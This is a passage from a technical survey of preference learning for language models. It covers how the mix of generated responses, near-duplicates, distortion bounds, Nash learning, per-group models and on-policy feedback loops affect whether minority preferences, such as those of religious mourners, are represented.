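A more even mix can also make people worse off on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people value one response at 10 and the rest value it at 0, for an average of 6. A second response averages 2.8, and a third is worth 2 to everyone. Most people prefer the first response to either of the others, but when all three appear equally often, the second has the highest Borda score because it beats the third 90% of the time. Under the weighted formula, the first response would win if the third made up less than a quarter of the data.

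### Why disagreement makes the mix matter

If a single set of rewards reproduced every p(y ≻ z) exactly, each bracket in the derivative would be zero, and the same rewards would be optimal for every μ. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gets even one pair wrong, some other distribution over the same responses leads to different rewards.

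In the condolences example, when the responses are equally common, the fitted model gives B a 58% chance of beating A, which is 18 points too high, and an 82% chance of beating C, which is 18 points too low. These errors cancel in B's average win rate. If A becomes more common, they no longer cancel, and the rewards have to change.

A population made up of different groups usually has this problem, because even if each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model perfectly, their pooled choices generally don't follow any single Bradley–Terry model.

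Training also changes how often the model writes each response. Suppose the developer starts with equal frequencies and trains the model with λ = 1. The new model writes A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. If the developer collects comparisons of the new model's responses and fits a reward model to those alone, A scores 0.56 and B 0.52. This reverses the first round, which favoured B, even though people's preferences have not changed. Munos and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model from one round goes out of date in the next because the distribution of responses has shifted.

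Some developers keep only the majority's answer to each pair before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that this leads to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. A would then win under any mix, since most people prefer it to both alternatives. But this stability comes from discarding the minority's choices, so the method treats a 60–40 split the same as unanimity.

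Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters score every response. According to Halpern and colleagues, this can break even the guarantee that a response everyone prefers gets the higher score. They describe a theorem by Ge and others in which a linear reward model ranks two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. Training finds the parameters that best fit the comparisons overall, so the model can get a unanimous comparison wrong if many other comparisons favor different parameters. The mix of responses helps determine which parameters fit best.

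### Near-duplicates

A generator can also change the mix by rewording the same response. Suppose there are five equally frequent condolences: two wordings of A, two of B and one of C. C makes up exactly 20%, so A and B tie. Adding a second wording of C puts B ahead, while adding a third wording of A instead puts A ahead. The developer learns nothing new about what people want from either addition.

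Social choice theorists call such near-copies clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if it meets two conditions when a response very close to an existing one is added. The existing rewards must barely change, and the two near-copies must get almost the same reward. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry estimation fails this test. This matters for language models because, as earlier measurements showed, a model often writes many versions of one dominant idea.

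The researchers illustrated this effect with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers made two datasets, one with additional near-copies of descriptions, and trained a reward model on each. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward under the model trained without the near-copies, while descriptions about art had the highest under the model trained with them.

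Their remedy is to give less weight to responses that are close to others. They represent each response as a point in a space and assign every location to the nearest response in the data. A response's weight is the share of the space assigned to it, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In one of their examples, the space is a square, and responses at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. After they add a near-copy of one of the responses with weight 0.375, the copy and the original have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly.

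Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator values similar responses similarly. In the Paris test, the average rewards for the three topics were about the same with and without the near-copies.

The test shows that clones can change the result, but not how often they do so in practice. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so sharply into topics. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas developers often generate fresh responses for each comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group appears in many comparisons.

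A more serious problem is that the weights depend on how the developer measures similarity. If the measure gives each of the three kinds of condolence a third of the space, B wins whatever the generator produces, but if it gives devotional replies less than a fifth, A always wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, the method means the developer has to specify when responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates.

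That choice could hurt religious mourners. Adding a sentence about prayer may barely change a response's embedding, so the method could treat a religious condolence as nearly identical to a secular one. This would violate the condition that people value similar responses similarly.

Weighting can't replace missing evidence either. If the data contain no devotional replies, their part of the space goes to the nearest replies, perhaps the gently spiritual ones.

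### How much people can lose

A change in the winner matters little if people like both responses about equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses y over z with probability

σ(β(u(y) − u(z))).

Here β describes how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 0, people choose at random. At β = 4.6, someone choosing between responses with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

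A method's distortion is, in the worst case, the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half of the average utility that was possible.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 4.6 and 19% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses its favourite, while the majority, which has little at stake, chooses against it only 61% of the time. Overall, every response wins half its comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, yet the minority's favourite has an average utility of about 0.19 and the others about 0.08.

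Gölz and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many responses. For large β, this is close to β/2. At β = 4.6, it is about 2.3.

With no KL penalty, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at most D², or about 5.5 at β = 4.6, for any μ that gives every response some probability. The distortion can be much higher when the trained model has to stay close to a reference policy.

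### When a tiny minority wins

Gölz and colleagues show this with a case involving three responses, a, b and c. A small minority values b at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. Nearly all the responses that people compare are c, but the reference policy almost never writes c and splits its probability evenly between a and b. (In the full proof, c is a large family of equivalent responses.)

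A limit on the KL divergence prevents the trained model from writing c often, so in effect the only options are a and b. RLHF selects b, even though most people prefer a, which also has the higher average utility.

This happens because the data seldom compare a with b, and their rewards depend almost entirely on how often each is chosen over c. The majority nearly always picks c over either of them, so its mild preference for a over b barely affects these comparisons. The minority nearly always picks b over c, but is indifferent between a and c, so it picks a over c half the time. As a result, b is chosen over c slightly more often than a is.

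The table works out the case at two values of β, using the minority's share from the proof, 10/(10 + e^β).

| | β = 4.6 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's share of the population | 9.2% | 0.045% |
| Chance that a beats c | 7.0% | 0.035% |
| Chance that b beats c | 10.0% | 0.050% |
| Chance that a beats b | 66% | 73% |
| Average utility of a | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average utility of b | 0.092 | 0.00045 |
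| Utility of a divided by utility of b | 2.2 | 220 |

The loss grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, one person in about 2,200 decides the outcome against nearly everyone else.

A skewed generator therefore does not always help the majority. A shortage of devotional condolences favoured the majority's first choice, but here an excess of c favours the response that almost everyone values least.

The extreme numbers depend on people choosing more reliably than is realistic. At β = 10, people would pick a worthless response over a perfect one only once in 22,000 comparisons. At β = 4.6, the loss is much smaller, but the mix of responses doesn't have to be as extreme. RLHF prefers b once c makes up about 85% of responses. A minority of 4% could also determine the result if c made up about 98%, and a would then be about five times as good as b on average.

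The case also depends on a large difference between the generator and the reference policy, which could arise when a developer trains on a public dataset.

Gölz and colleagues prove an even worse result for pairs whose two responses are not drawn independently. For some ways of choosing these pairs, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any β above zero. The ordinary Borda score no longer describes the ranking, because each response can be compared with a different mix of other responses. The Borda guarantee therefore doesn't hold for NC sampling. The theorem shows that some ways of pairing responses cause large losses, but not that NC sampling is one of them.

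### Nash learning

One reply to all this is to stop compressing preferences into a single reward. Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues introduced, trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would choose. It then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

π* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

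where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The name comes from game theory, because two players who both use this policy are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for each pair equals the share of people who prefer one response to the other. Changing μ alters how often a pair appears, but not that share. In the three-response case, the Nash policy compares a with b directly and chooses a.

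Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds D, about β/2 for large β, whatever μ, the reference policy and the KL limit are. No method can guarantee less. The proof compares the Nash policy with the best permitted policy. The Nash policy must win at least half the time, or it would have a losing match against a permitted opponent. If U is average utility, the Bradley–Terry curve also implies that

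P(Nash ≻ best) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(Nash) − (σ(β) − ½) · U(best).

The left side is at least zero, so U(best)/U(Nash) is at most β/(4σ(β) − 2), which equals D. The bound also holds when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

But a method whose result doesn't depend on the generator can still give minorities the response they like least. Among the three condolences, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the unpenalised Nash policy always gives A. The 40% who like A least get it under every mix of responses, including the equal mix that led the reward model to favour B.

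Nash learning gives a mixture of responses when majority preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose combined preferences make y₂ beat y₁, y₁ beat y₃ and y₃ beat y₂. If the types are equally common, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. If one type is slightly rarer, the Nash policy changes slightly, while a policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward gives only one response.

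The bound on distortion applies to average utility across the whole population, so it can hold even if one group gets nothing it wants. A guarantee for each group requires a different approach, such as learning each group's preferences separately.

The bound also requires every response to have a positive probability under μ, and it applies in the limit of unlimited data. With n comparisons, the error depends on n × μ_min², where μ_min is the probability of the rarest response. Two responses that each appear once in a thousand draws are paired only about twice in a million comparisons. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data a preference model can still depend on the generator, because it is less accurate where it has fewer training examples. Nash learning removes the weighting by frequency, but it can't recover preferences about responses that are absent from the data.

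The Nash solution only partly solves the problem of clones. Halpern and colleagues report that exact duplicates don't affect it, but near-duplicates can change it, however close they are to the original.

The case for Nash learning's insensitivity to μ is mainly theoretical. Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, and the best version beat their RLHF model about 60% of the time. They warn against treating this as a fair comparison, since the two methods relied on different learned models and they had not tuned the settings thoroughly. They also did not compare generators, which a test of insensitivity to μ would require.

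Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the generator and the reference policy are the same, as they often are in practice. Their exponential example needs c to be common in the data and rare under the reference policy, so it does not apply in this case. They know only that RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β, roughly twice that of Nash learning. The order of the three condolences can still change with the mix when one model serves as both.

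## Learning a separate model for each group

When groups disagree, a developer can learn each group's preferences separately instead of averaging their choices. In the example of the three condolences, this solves the weighting problem. The 60% who rank them A, B, C would get the secular reply (A), and the 40% who rank them B, C, A would get the gently spiritual one (B). Each group's members agree, so their favourite has the highest Borda score within the group under any mix of responses. But the 40% can get reply B only if the generator wrote it often enough for them to compare it with something else. Methods for separating groups therefore depend on which responses people have compared, and they make very different assumptions about those comparisons.

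### Groups without labels

Many datasets don't record which group an annotator belongs to, which is a problem even for a developer who wants a single model for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that a developer can't learn the average reward across types of user from anonymous comparisons. A second comparison from the same person allows a partial correction to DPO.

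If every type labels every pair, a DPO-style loss can find the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types chose the same response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that they all choose y₁ rather than all choosing y₂ equal the exponential of their summed reward differences, from which the average difference can be calculated. But types with opposed preferences seldom agree. If one type values a religious reply 3 units above a secular one and another values it 3 units below, they will agree on only about 9% of such pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this kind can use the remaining pairs and still find the right policy. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding those pairs but requires more training and storage.

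To do that, a developer first has to find the types. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that one comparison per person isn't enough. Suppose a reply's reward is a weighted sum of its features, half the people have weights w, and the other half have the opposite weights, −w. If two replies differ in their features by z, the share of people who choose the first is

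½σ(w·z) + ½σ(−w·z) = ½,

whatever z is. A population that didn't care about any of the features would produce the same data, so neither more people nor more varied pairs can distinguish the two.

A choice among three replies can. Let the secular, gently spiritual and devotional condolences have religious content of 0, ½ and 1, and let people's weight on religious content be either 3 or −3. If the chance of choosing a reply is proportional to the exponential of its reward, people choose as follows:

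| Population | Secular | Gently spiritual | Devotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has weight 3 | 4% | 18% | 79% |
| Everyone has weight −3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Half have each weight | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The middle reply's unpopularity reveals the split. With a single weight, its reward would be halfway between the other two, so it could never be the least popular. This inference assumes a linear reward. If the reward weren't linear, the same 41–18–41 pattern could come from identical people who all mildly disliked the gently spiritual reply.

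Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from econometrics, which shows that with a linear reward and infinitely many people, one choice per person among at least three responses identifies the whole distribution of weights. The theorem puts a technical limit on extreme weights and requires that the responses people see not depend on their type, which is doubtful when people write their own prompts. It also requires the responses' features to vary in every direction. If all the responses are secular, for example, offering three instead of two still can't show how much weight people give to faith.

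One test of the idea used simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The algorithm alternated between estimating how likely each person was to belong to each type and training one model per type on choices weighted by those probabilities. When people chose between two phrases, the best model for each of the opposite personalities predicted 52% and 55% of their choices. With three phrases, the figure was 58% for both, far below the 76% and 77% achieved by models trained on the true types. Adding the third option slightly lowered accuracy for the third personality, from 65% to 63%. Some of the gain may reflect that a choice among three options carries more information. The phrases came from a personality inventory, so they varied on the traits that separated the types.

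Another solution is to collect many comparisons from each person. If the pairs vary in every direction, a person's choices can reveal their weights without any three-way questions, though the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features. A skewed generator undermines this approach too. If each person judges 20 independently drawn pairs, about 20% of people would never see a pair with contrasting stances at p = 0.04, and 96% would never see one at p = 0.001. If two types differ only on that stance, these people's choices are equally likely under either type, so the algorithm can't identify their type.

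### Pooling people who seem alike

Because each person supplies so little data, most methods also use data from other people. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person's preferences as a mixture of a few prototypes. Everyone's comparisons help train the prototypes, and a new person needs only enough comparisons to estimate their own mixture.

In one test, the simulated majority preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts and the minority preferred shorter ones. Given ten comparisons from each new person, PAL predicted 92% of their choices, while an earlier personalised version of DPO predicted about 55%. But two summaries nearly always differ in length, so almost every pair was informative. The theory also assumes favourable data, with compared items spread evenly over all directions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL with fixed prototypes won't work for new people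 whose preferences aren't a mixture of those prototypes.

On an existing dataset of image preferences, PAL beat the previous best model even with a single prototype. Chen and colleagues suggest that such datasets contain little disagreement because annotators follow strict rubrics and a few people supply much of the data. A dataset would also show little disagreement if the candidates didn't differ on what divides people. A good fit with one prototype is therefore weak evidence that people agree.

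Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, don't assume balanced data. For each person, they add up the feature differences in that person's pairs to form an information matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the pairs reveal about the least-covered direction, and the margin of error on the person's weights shrinks with the square root of that eigenvalue. The method links two people only if

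distance between their estimated weights < γ − (sum of their margins of error),

where γ is a threshold the developer chooses, and a further setting can make the margins wider.

If two people have never seen a pair that differed in religious content, each person's margin is above 1, however many comparisons they have made. Weight vectors in this setup are at most 2 apart, so the method would link these people only at a threshold too high to separate anyone. Not linking them is sensible, since people who agree about warmth may disagree about faith, but it leaves each of them with only their own data.

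For people whom the method does link, the error in the final policy is at most of order

√d · (1 + γ√N′) / √e,

where d is the number of features, N′ is the number of comparisons borrowed from people whose preferences actually differ, and e is the smallest eigenvalue of the pooled information matrix. A higher threshold brings in more data but also more bias. Pooling raises e only if somebody's comparisons cover the weak direction, and people who all judged the same generator's responses are likely to share the same gap.

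Liu and colleagues therefore add a stage in which the algorithm chooses new comparisons for the person it is trying to serve, in the direction the old data cover least. They prove that when the old data are badly unbalanced, one chosen comparison can be as useful as up to d ordinary ones. In experiments on synthetic data and Reddit summaries, the method did 58% better than a version that added random comparisons. However, the algorithm selects from an existing set of responses, so it can include a faith-affirming reply in a comparison only if the set already contains one, which depends on how developers generate candidates.

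### Guarantees for known groups

When a developer knows who belongs to which group, the simplest approach is to train a separate model on each group's comparisons. This is harder when groups overlap. For example, an older woman who works from home belongs to several groups but receives one response. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group could create 2^K learning problems for K groups, each with very little data.

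*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids this with a method called GLHF. The method keeps one set of response probabilities for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the sets for their groups. Each person supplies one comparison, which updates the set for every group they belong to.

The setup has one prompt and a fixed menu of m responses. For every group at once, the method limits how much the group could prefer some other fixed mixture of those responses. If the group makes up a share s of the population and n people each make one comparison, then with high probability the other mixture's chance of winning minus its chance of losing is at most

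8√(RH/(sn)) + 8RH/(sn).

The error is therefore roughly proportional to 1/√(sn), where sn is the expected number of comparisons from the group. If a group is half as large, the whole sample must have twice as many people to reach the same error. H grows only slowly with the number of groups, and R depends on how the developer chooses pairs. R is m(m − 1)/2 if every pair on the menu is equally likely, and m − 1 if one response comes from the current policy and the other is drawn at random from the rest. Both schemes guarantee that people compare every response on the menu, which ordinary sampling from a language model does not.

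As the error shrinks to zero, the bound on each group's distortion (the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the group gets) approaches the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population. The constants in the bound are very conservative. With four responses, six groups, 95% confidence and a KL limit of 0.5, the formula guarantees a margin below 0.1 only after nearly 200,000 comparisons from a group.

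The method did much better than that in practice. Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured distortion on the ratings of held-out people. The six groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The distortion for whichever group did worst averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population.

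Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12. The population-wide methods raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups, so they did worse than random serving on this measure. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six fixed answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas, and GLHF scored 1.07 compared with 1.36 for Nash learning.

### When the menu leaves out what a group wants

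Because the benchmark comes from the menu, a group can appear well served while getting very little if the response it wants isn't there.

Suppose a group of religious mourners values a faith-affirming reply at 1, a warm secular reply at 0.3 and a cool secular reply at 0.1, but the menu contains only the two secular replies. Given enough comparisons, GLHF learns to give the group the warm one. That is the best reply available, so the group's distortion is 1, a perfect score. Secular mourners who value the warm reply at 1 get the same score, although they are more than three times as satisfied.

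The table shows how the religious group's distortion depends on the benchmark when the developer always gives the warm reply. In the middle row, the reference policy affirms faith once in a thousand replies and nearly always gives the warm reply otherwise. With a KL limit of 0.5 from that reference, a policy can affirm faith in at most about 13% of its replies.

| Faith-affirming reply | Utility the group gets | Best utility permitted | Distortion |
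|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the menu | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| On the menu but rare in the reference policy, KL limit 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| On the menu, no KL limit | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.3 |

Learning more about the group doesn't reveal the omission. Brodkey and colleagues prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when its members share a favourite that the KL limit allows. In the first row, the mourners meet this condition because they all prefer the warm reply to the cool one.

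The guarantee is still useful for dividing a given set of responses fairly. A developer could also make the menu longer, but that requires more comparisons. Going from four responses to 40 multiplies R by 13 if one response in each pair comes from the current policy, and by 130 if every pair is equally likely. If the longer menu contained only secular condolences, the extra comparisons would not help the religious group.

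### Choosing whose labels to buy

Human labels are expensive, so developers may let an AI system predict most of them and ask people about the rest. The AI will predict some people's preferences worse than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to decide whose labels to buy. For each person and prompt, there are two fixed candidate responses. The method estimates the value of asking about them as roughly

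(expected error of the AI's label) × (priority of the person) × (current label quality for that person)^(ρ − 1).

When ρ is below 1, the last factor favours people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. The developer sets the priorities, and three other language models help estimate the errors. With ρ = 1, doubling the priority of a random tenth of the people gave them more than a third of the budget.

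Ding and colleagues trained one model entirely on AI labels and another entirely on the true labels, then measured how well each predicted preferences on new comparisons. Selecting 20% of the true labels with their method recovered 75–86% of the gap between the two. The best competing method recovered 50–59%, but its predictions scored only 0.3–0.5 percentage points lower. The true labels, which the researchers revealed as if they had asked someone, were synthetic preferences from a dataset of imagined people. In a small follow-up, 13 human raters judged which models' responses suited the imagined people's profiles, rather than the raters themselves. They ranked the new method's responses above those from random selection and about level with those from training on all the true labels.

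The method improves labels on existing pairs but doesn't add new pairs. Once the developer has bought all of a religious mourner's labels, the mourner's label quality reaches its maximum of 1, even if no response in those pairs mentions faith.

The scoring rule can also favour uninformative pairs, because it treats a bought label as removing all error, including the randomness in a person's choice. The expected error is 0.25 for a pair on which the AI correctly predicts a 50–50 choice, but about 0.05 for one on which it correctly predicts a 95% preference. A near-tie between two similar condolences could therefore score higher than a pair with clearly different stances, unless the other models' predictions suggest that the AI is wrong about the second pair.

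### Changing the annotators but not the responses

Experiments with different demographic groups show how much can change when the responses stay the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses from a shared pool of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, and one small open model wrote all the responses.

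Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 28% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in points on the five-point scale.

The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o mini scored the results.

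| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant, at about three to five percentage points, so who provides the ratings affects the trained model. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to no fine-tuning, while using a majority vote reduced it by 0.158.

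People in the same demographic group did not share a single preference. Agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A separate model for women or conservatives would therefore still average over people who disagree.

Ali and colleagues describe their work as complementary to that of Zhang and colleagues, who kept the labelling rule fixed and changed the responses. The two studies measured different outcomes, so comparing their effect sizes can't show whether the annotators or the responses matter more. Neither study varied the annotators and the responses together, so they also can't show whether recruiting different people has a larger effect when the responses differ more.

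The choice of response model also made an effect of demographics easier to find. Ali and colleagues picked a model without safety filtering because it would produce a broad range of problematic responses, which gave raters plenty of toxicity to disagree about. If they had studied a quality that the model seldom expressed, the same raters would have had much less opportunity to show their differences.

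## Generating responses that differ more

Modelling groups separately can't help if the data lacks the responses that would distinguish them, so the other remedy is to show annotators responses that differ more. Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale in Community Alignment, a dataset they built with negatively correlated (NC) sampling. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

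### The Community Alignment dataset

Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses. On the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among one default response and three NC responses that the model wrote together. On later turns, they chose among four NC responses. The instruction asked for "diverse values", as in the earlier experiments, but it also banned openings such as "From Y perspective", which some models in those experiments had learned to use.

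The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an outside standard. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used data from 200 of the annotators who worked in English. They had a median of 225 response pairs each, roughly ten times as much data per person as PRISM provided.

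At least ten annotators judged the same set of responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about a fixed set of responses. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so two people's choices could differ because they had seen different things. Ten people give only a rough estimate for any one prompt. A response that half the population prefers would get between three and seven of the ten votes about 89% of the time. Researchers also can't tell from an even split on one prompt whether people disagree or don't care. But most annotators judged many prompts, so researchers can check whether the people who choose a traditional response to one prompt also do so for others. The survey of 15,000 people had too few choices per person for this check.

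Verhoeven and colleagues point out the drawback that annotators picked only their favourite of the four responses, so the order of the other three is unknown. This can matter a great deal to a minority. In the earlier example of three condolences, 60% of people rank them secular, gently spiritual, devotional, and 40% rank them gently spiritual, devotional, secular. If everyone ranks all three, the gently spiritual reply gets the highest reward. But if people pick only a favourite, and the developer records it as beating the other two, the secular reply gets the highest reward, because it beats the gently spiritual one 60% of the time and the devotional one never wins. The data no longer show that 40% of people like the secular reply least.

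Picking one of four responses still reveals more than picking one of two. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that it can expose opposed groups that choices between two would miss.

More varied responses also don't correct for who the annotators were. The instructions were in English and annotators had to explain some choices in English, so they all needed to know some English. Only 8% of the American annotators had no education beyond secondary school, while 42% had at least some graduate education. The researchers built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them on education.

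### Collecting comparisons during training

Community Alignment is a fixed dataset. A developer with a steady supply of labels could instead collect new comparisons as the model trains. In each round of this on-policy approach, the current model writes pairs of responses, annotators label them, and DPO updates the model. Kim and colleagues prove that this improves coverage. If the first batch is large enough, the updated model is closer to the target policy, so its responses cover the target better and the next batch is more informative.

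The savings can be large. To reduce the error to ε, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. An on-policy learner needs on the order of

the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε),

where R limits how far the target can be from the starting model. With C = 1,000, R = 3.5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,600 comparisons instead of 100,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The first batch still has to contain at least about C comparisons, because the starting model writes its responses.

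On-policy training also did better in practice. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 32% to 45% after three on-policy rounds, but only to 41% after training on a fixed set of responses. A single reward model supplied all the labels, so this test involved no disagreement between labelers.

Kim and colleagues define the target in their theorem as the best policy for a single Bradley–Terry reward. If people disagree and a developer pools all their labels, coverage improves for what the pooled labels favour, but it can get worse for a group that wants something else.

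If a stance appears in 4% of responses and 70% of labels are against it, a reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the stance a reward of ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, relative to the alternative. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the stance by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The developer might then use the trained model as both the response generator and the reference policy for the next round.

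The table compares this with a separate model for a group in which 80% of labels favour the stance. That model writes the responses the group compares, and its odds of taking the stance quadruple each round.

| | Pooled labels: share taking the stance | Pooled labels: informative pairs | Group's own labels: share taking the stance | Group's own labels: informative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 7.7% | 4% | 7.7% |
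| After one round | 1.8% | 3.4% | 14% | 24% |
| After two rounds | 0.8% | 1.5% | 40% | 48% |

With pooled labels, the coverage ratio for people who always want the stance rises from 25 to about 132 in two rounds. With the group's own labels, the same procedure produces more of the comparisons the group needs. These figures are illustrative, because real training doesn't fit the reward exactly or reach the exact optimum, and the stance may matter for only some prompts.

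The decline continues only because the developer resets the reference policy. If the reference remained the starting model, the stance would stay at 1.8% no matter how many rounds followed. Kim and colleagues warn against resetting it because the effect of the reward compounds. With exact optimisation and an unchanged reward, K rounds at strength λ produce the same model as one round at λ/K. As K grows, the model ends up giving only the response with the highest reward.

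But a fixed reference offers little protection when the penalty is weak. According to Kim and colleagues, developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. At λ = 0.1, a single round would reduce the stance to about one response in 115,000.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that developers sometimes refresh the reference, and that widely used open-source software supports this. They analyse a close relative of DPO in which each trained model influences both the responses and the reference policy for the next round. If updates are too aggressive and most responses come from the current model, the model can collapse onto a few responses when people's preferences form a consistent ranking, or swing back and forth indefinitely when they form a cycle. Keeping the reference fixed and taking more responses from other sources both make training more stable.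 *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains for plurality over several rounds and keeps the starting model as the reference throughout.

### Measured feedback loops

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when models train repeatedly on their own responses. They first used DPO to give a small model, Qwen3-4B, a trait such as superstitious optimism. In each later round, they sampled responses from the latest model, labelled them as preferred to the original model's responses, and ran DPO again.

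When each round continued from the latest model, the trait often grew stronger, and in some runs it became extreme. The trait grew in only one configuration when each round restarted from the original model, and there it stopped growing after the second round. Roe and colleagues also had models imitate their predecessors' responses without preference labels, and traits then usually stayed the same or faded.

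These results fit the warning about resetting, but they don't isolate its effect. Each round used its starting model as the reference policy, so the starting weights and the reference changed together. The labels came from a rule that always preferred the newest model's response, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that a loop can amplify a favoured trait, but it did not track whether an unpopular stance disappeared, which is the concern for minorities.

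The models' word choices at first became less predictable as the trait grew. A developer monitoring such a loop who tracked only the variety of the text could therefore conclude that nothing was narrowing.

Recommender systems also learn from reactions to their own suggestions, and there is some evidence that they can amplify majority preferences. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) cites work by Mansoury and others in which combining users' feedback had this effect and also reduced variety.

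### Choosing responses by optimal design

Kim and colleagues also propose using optimal experimental design to choose part of the data before training. They aim to find the mix of responses that makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible.

Suppose condolences differ only in whether they affirm faith, and a share p of them do. The uncertainty about a reply's reward, relative to the average reply, is proportional to its squared distance from the average feature value, divided by the variance of the feature. This gives

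- (1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)] = (1 − p)/p for a faith-affirming reply, and
- p² / [p(1 − p)] = p/(1 − p) for a secular one.

The larger of these is 999 at p = 0.001 and 24 at p = 0.04. It is smallest at p = ½, where both equal 1, so in the best design half the replies affirm faith.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, in general, the lowest achievable value with d features is d. If condolences vary in warmth, length and religious content, a developer can reach the minimum of 3 by using all eight combinations equally often. Length and religious content then vary independently, so the reward model can learn a separate weight for each.

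When there are many prompts, the method finds a mix of responses for each prompt and then decides how often to use each prompt. In each of two rounds, half the data comes from this design and half from the current model. Kim and colleagues prove that the method then needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The starting model's coverage no longer appears in the formula.

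The design helps minorities because it depends on the features of the responses, not on anyone's labels. The designed half of the data will still include faith-affirming replies no matter how many annotators oppose them. But the guarantee is for one reward, so learning what each group wants still requires enough labels from that group.

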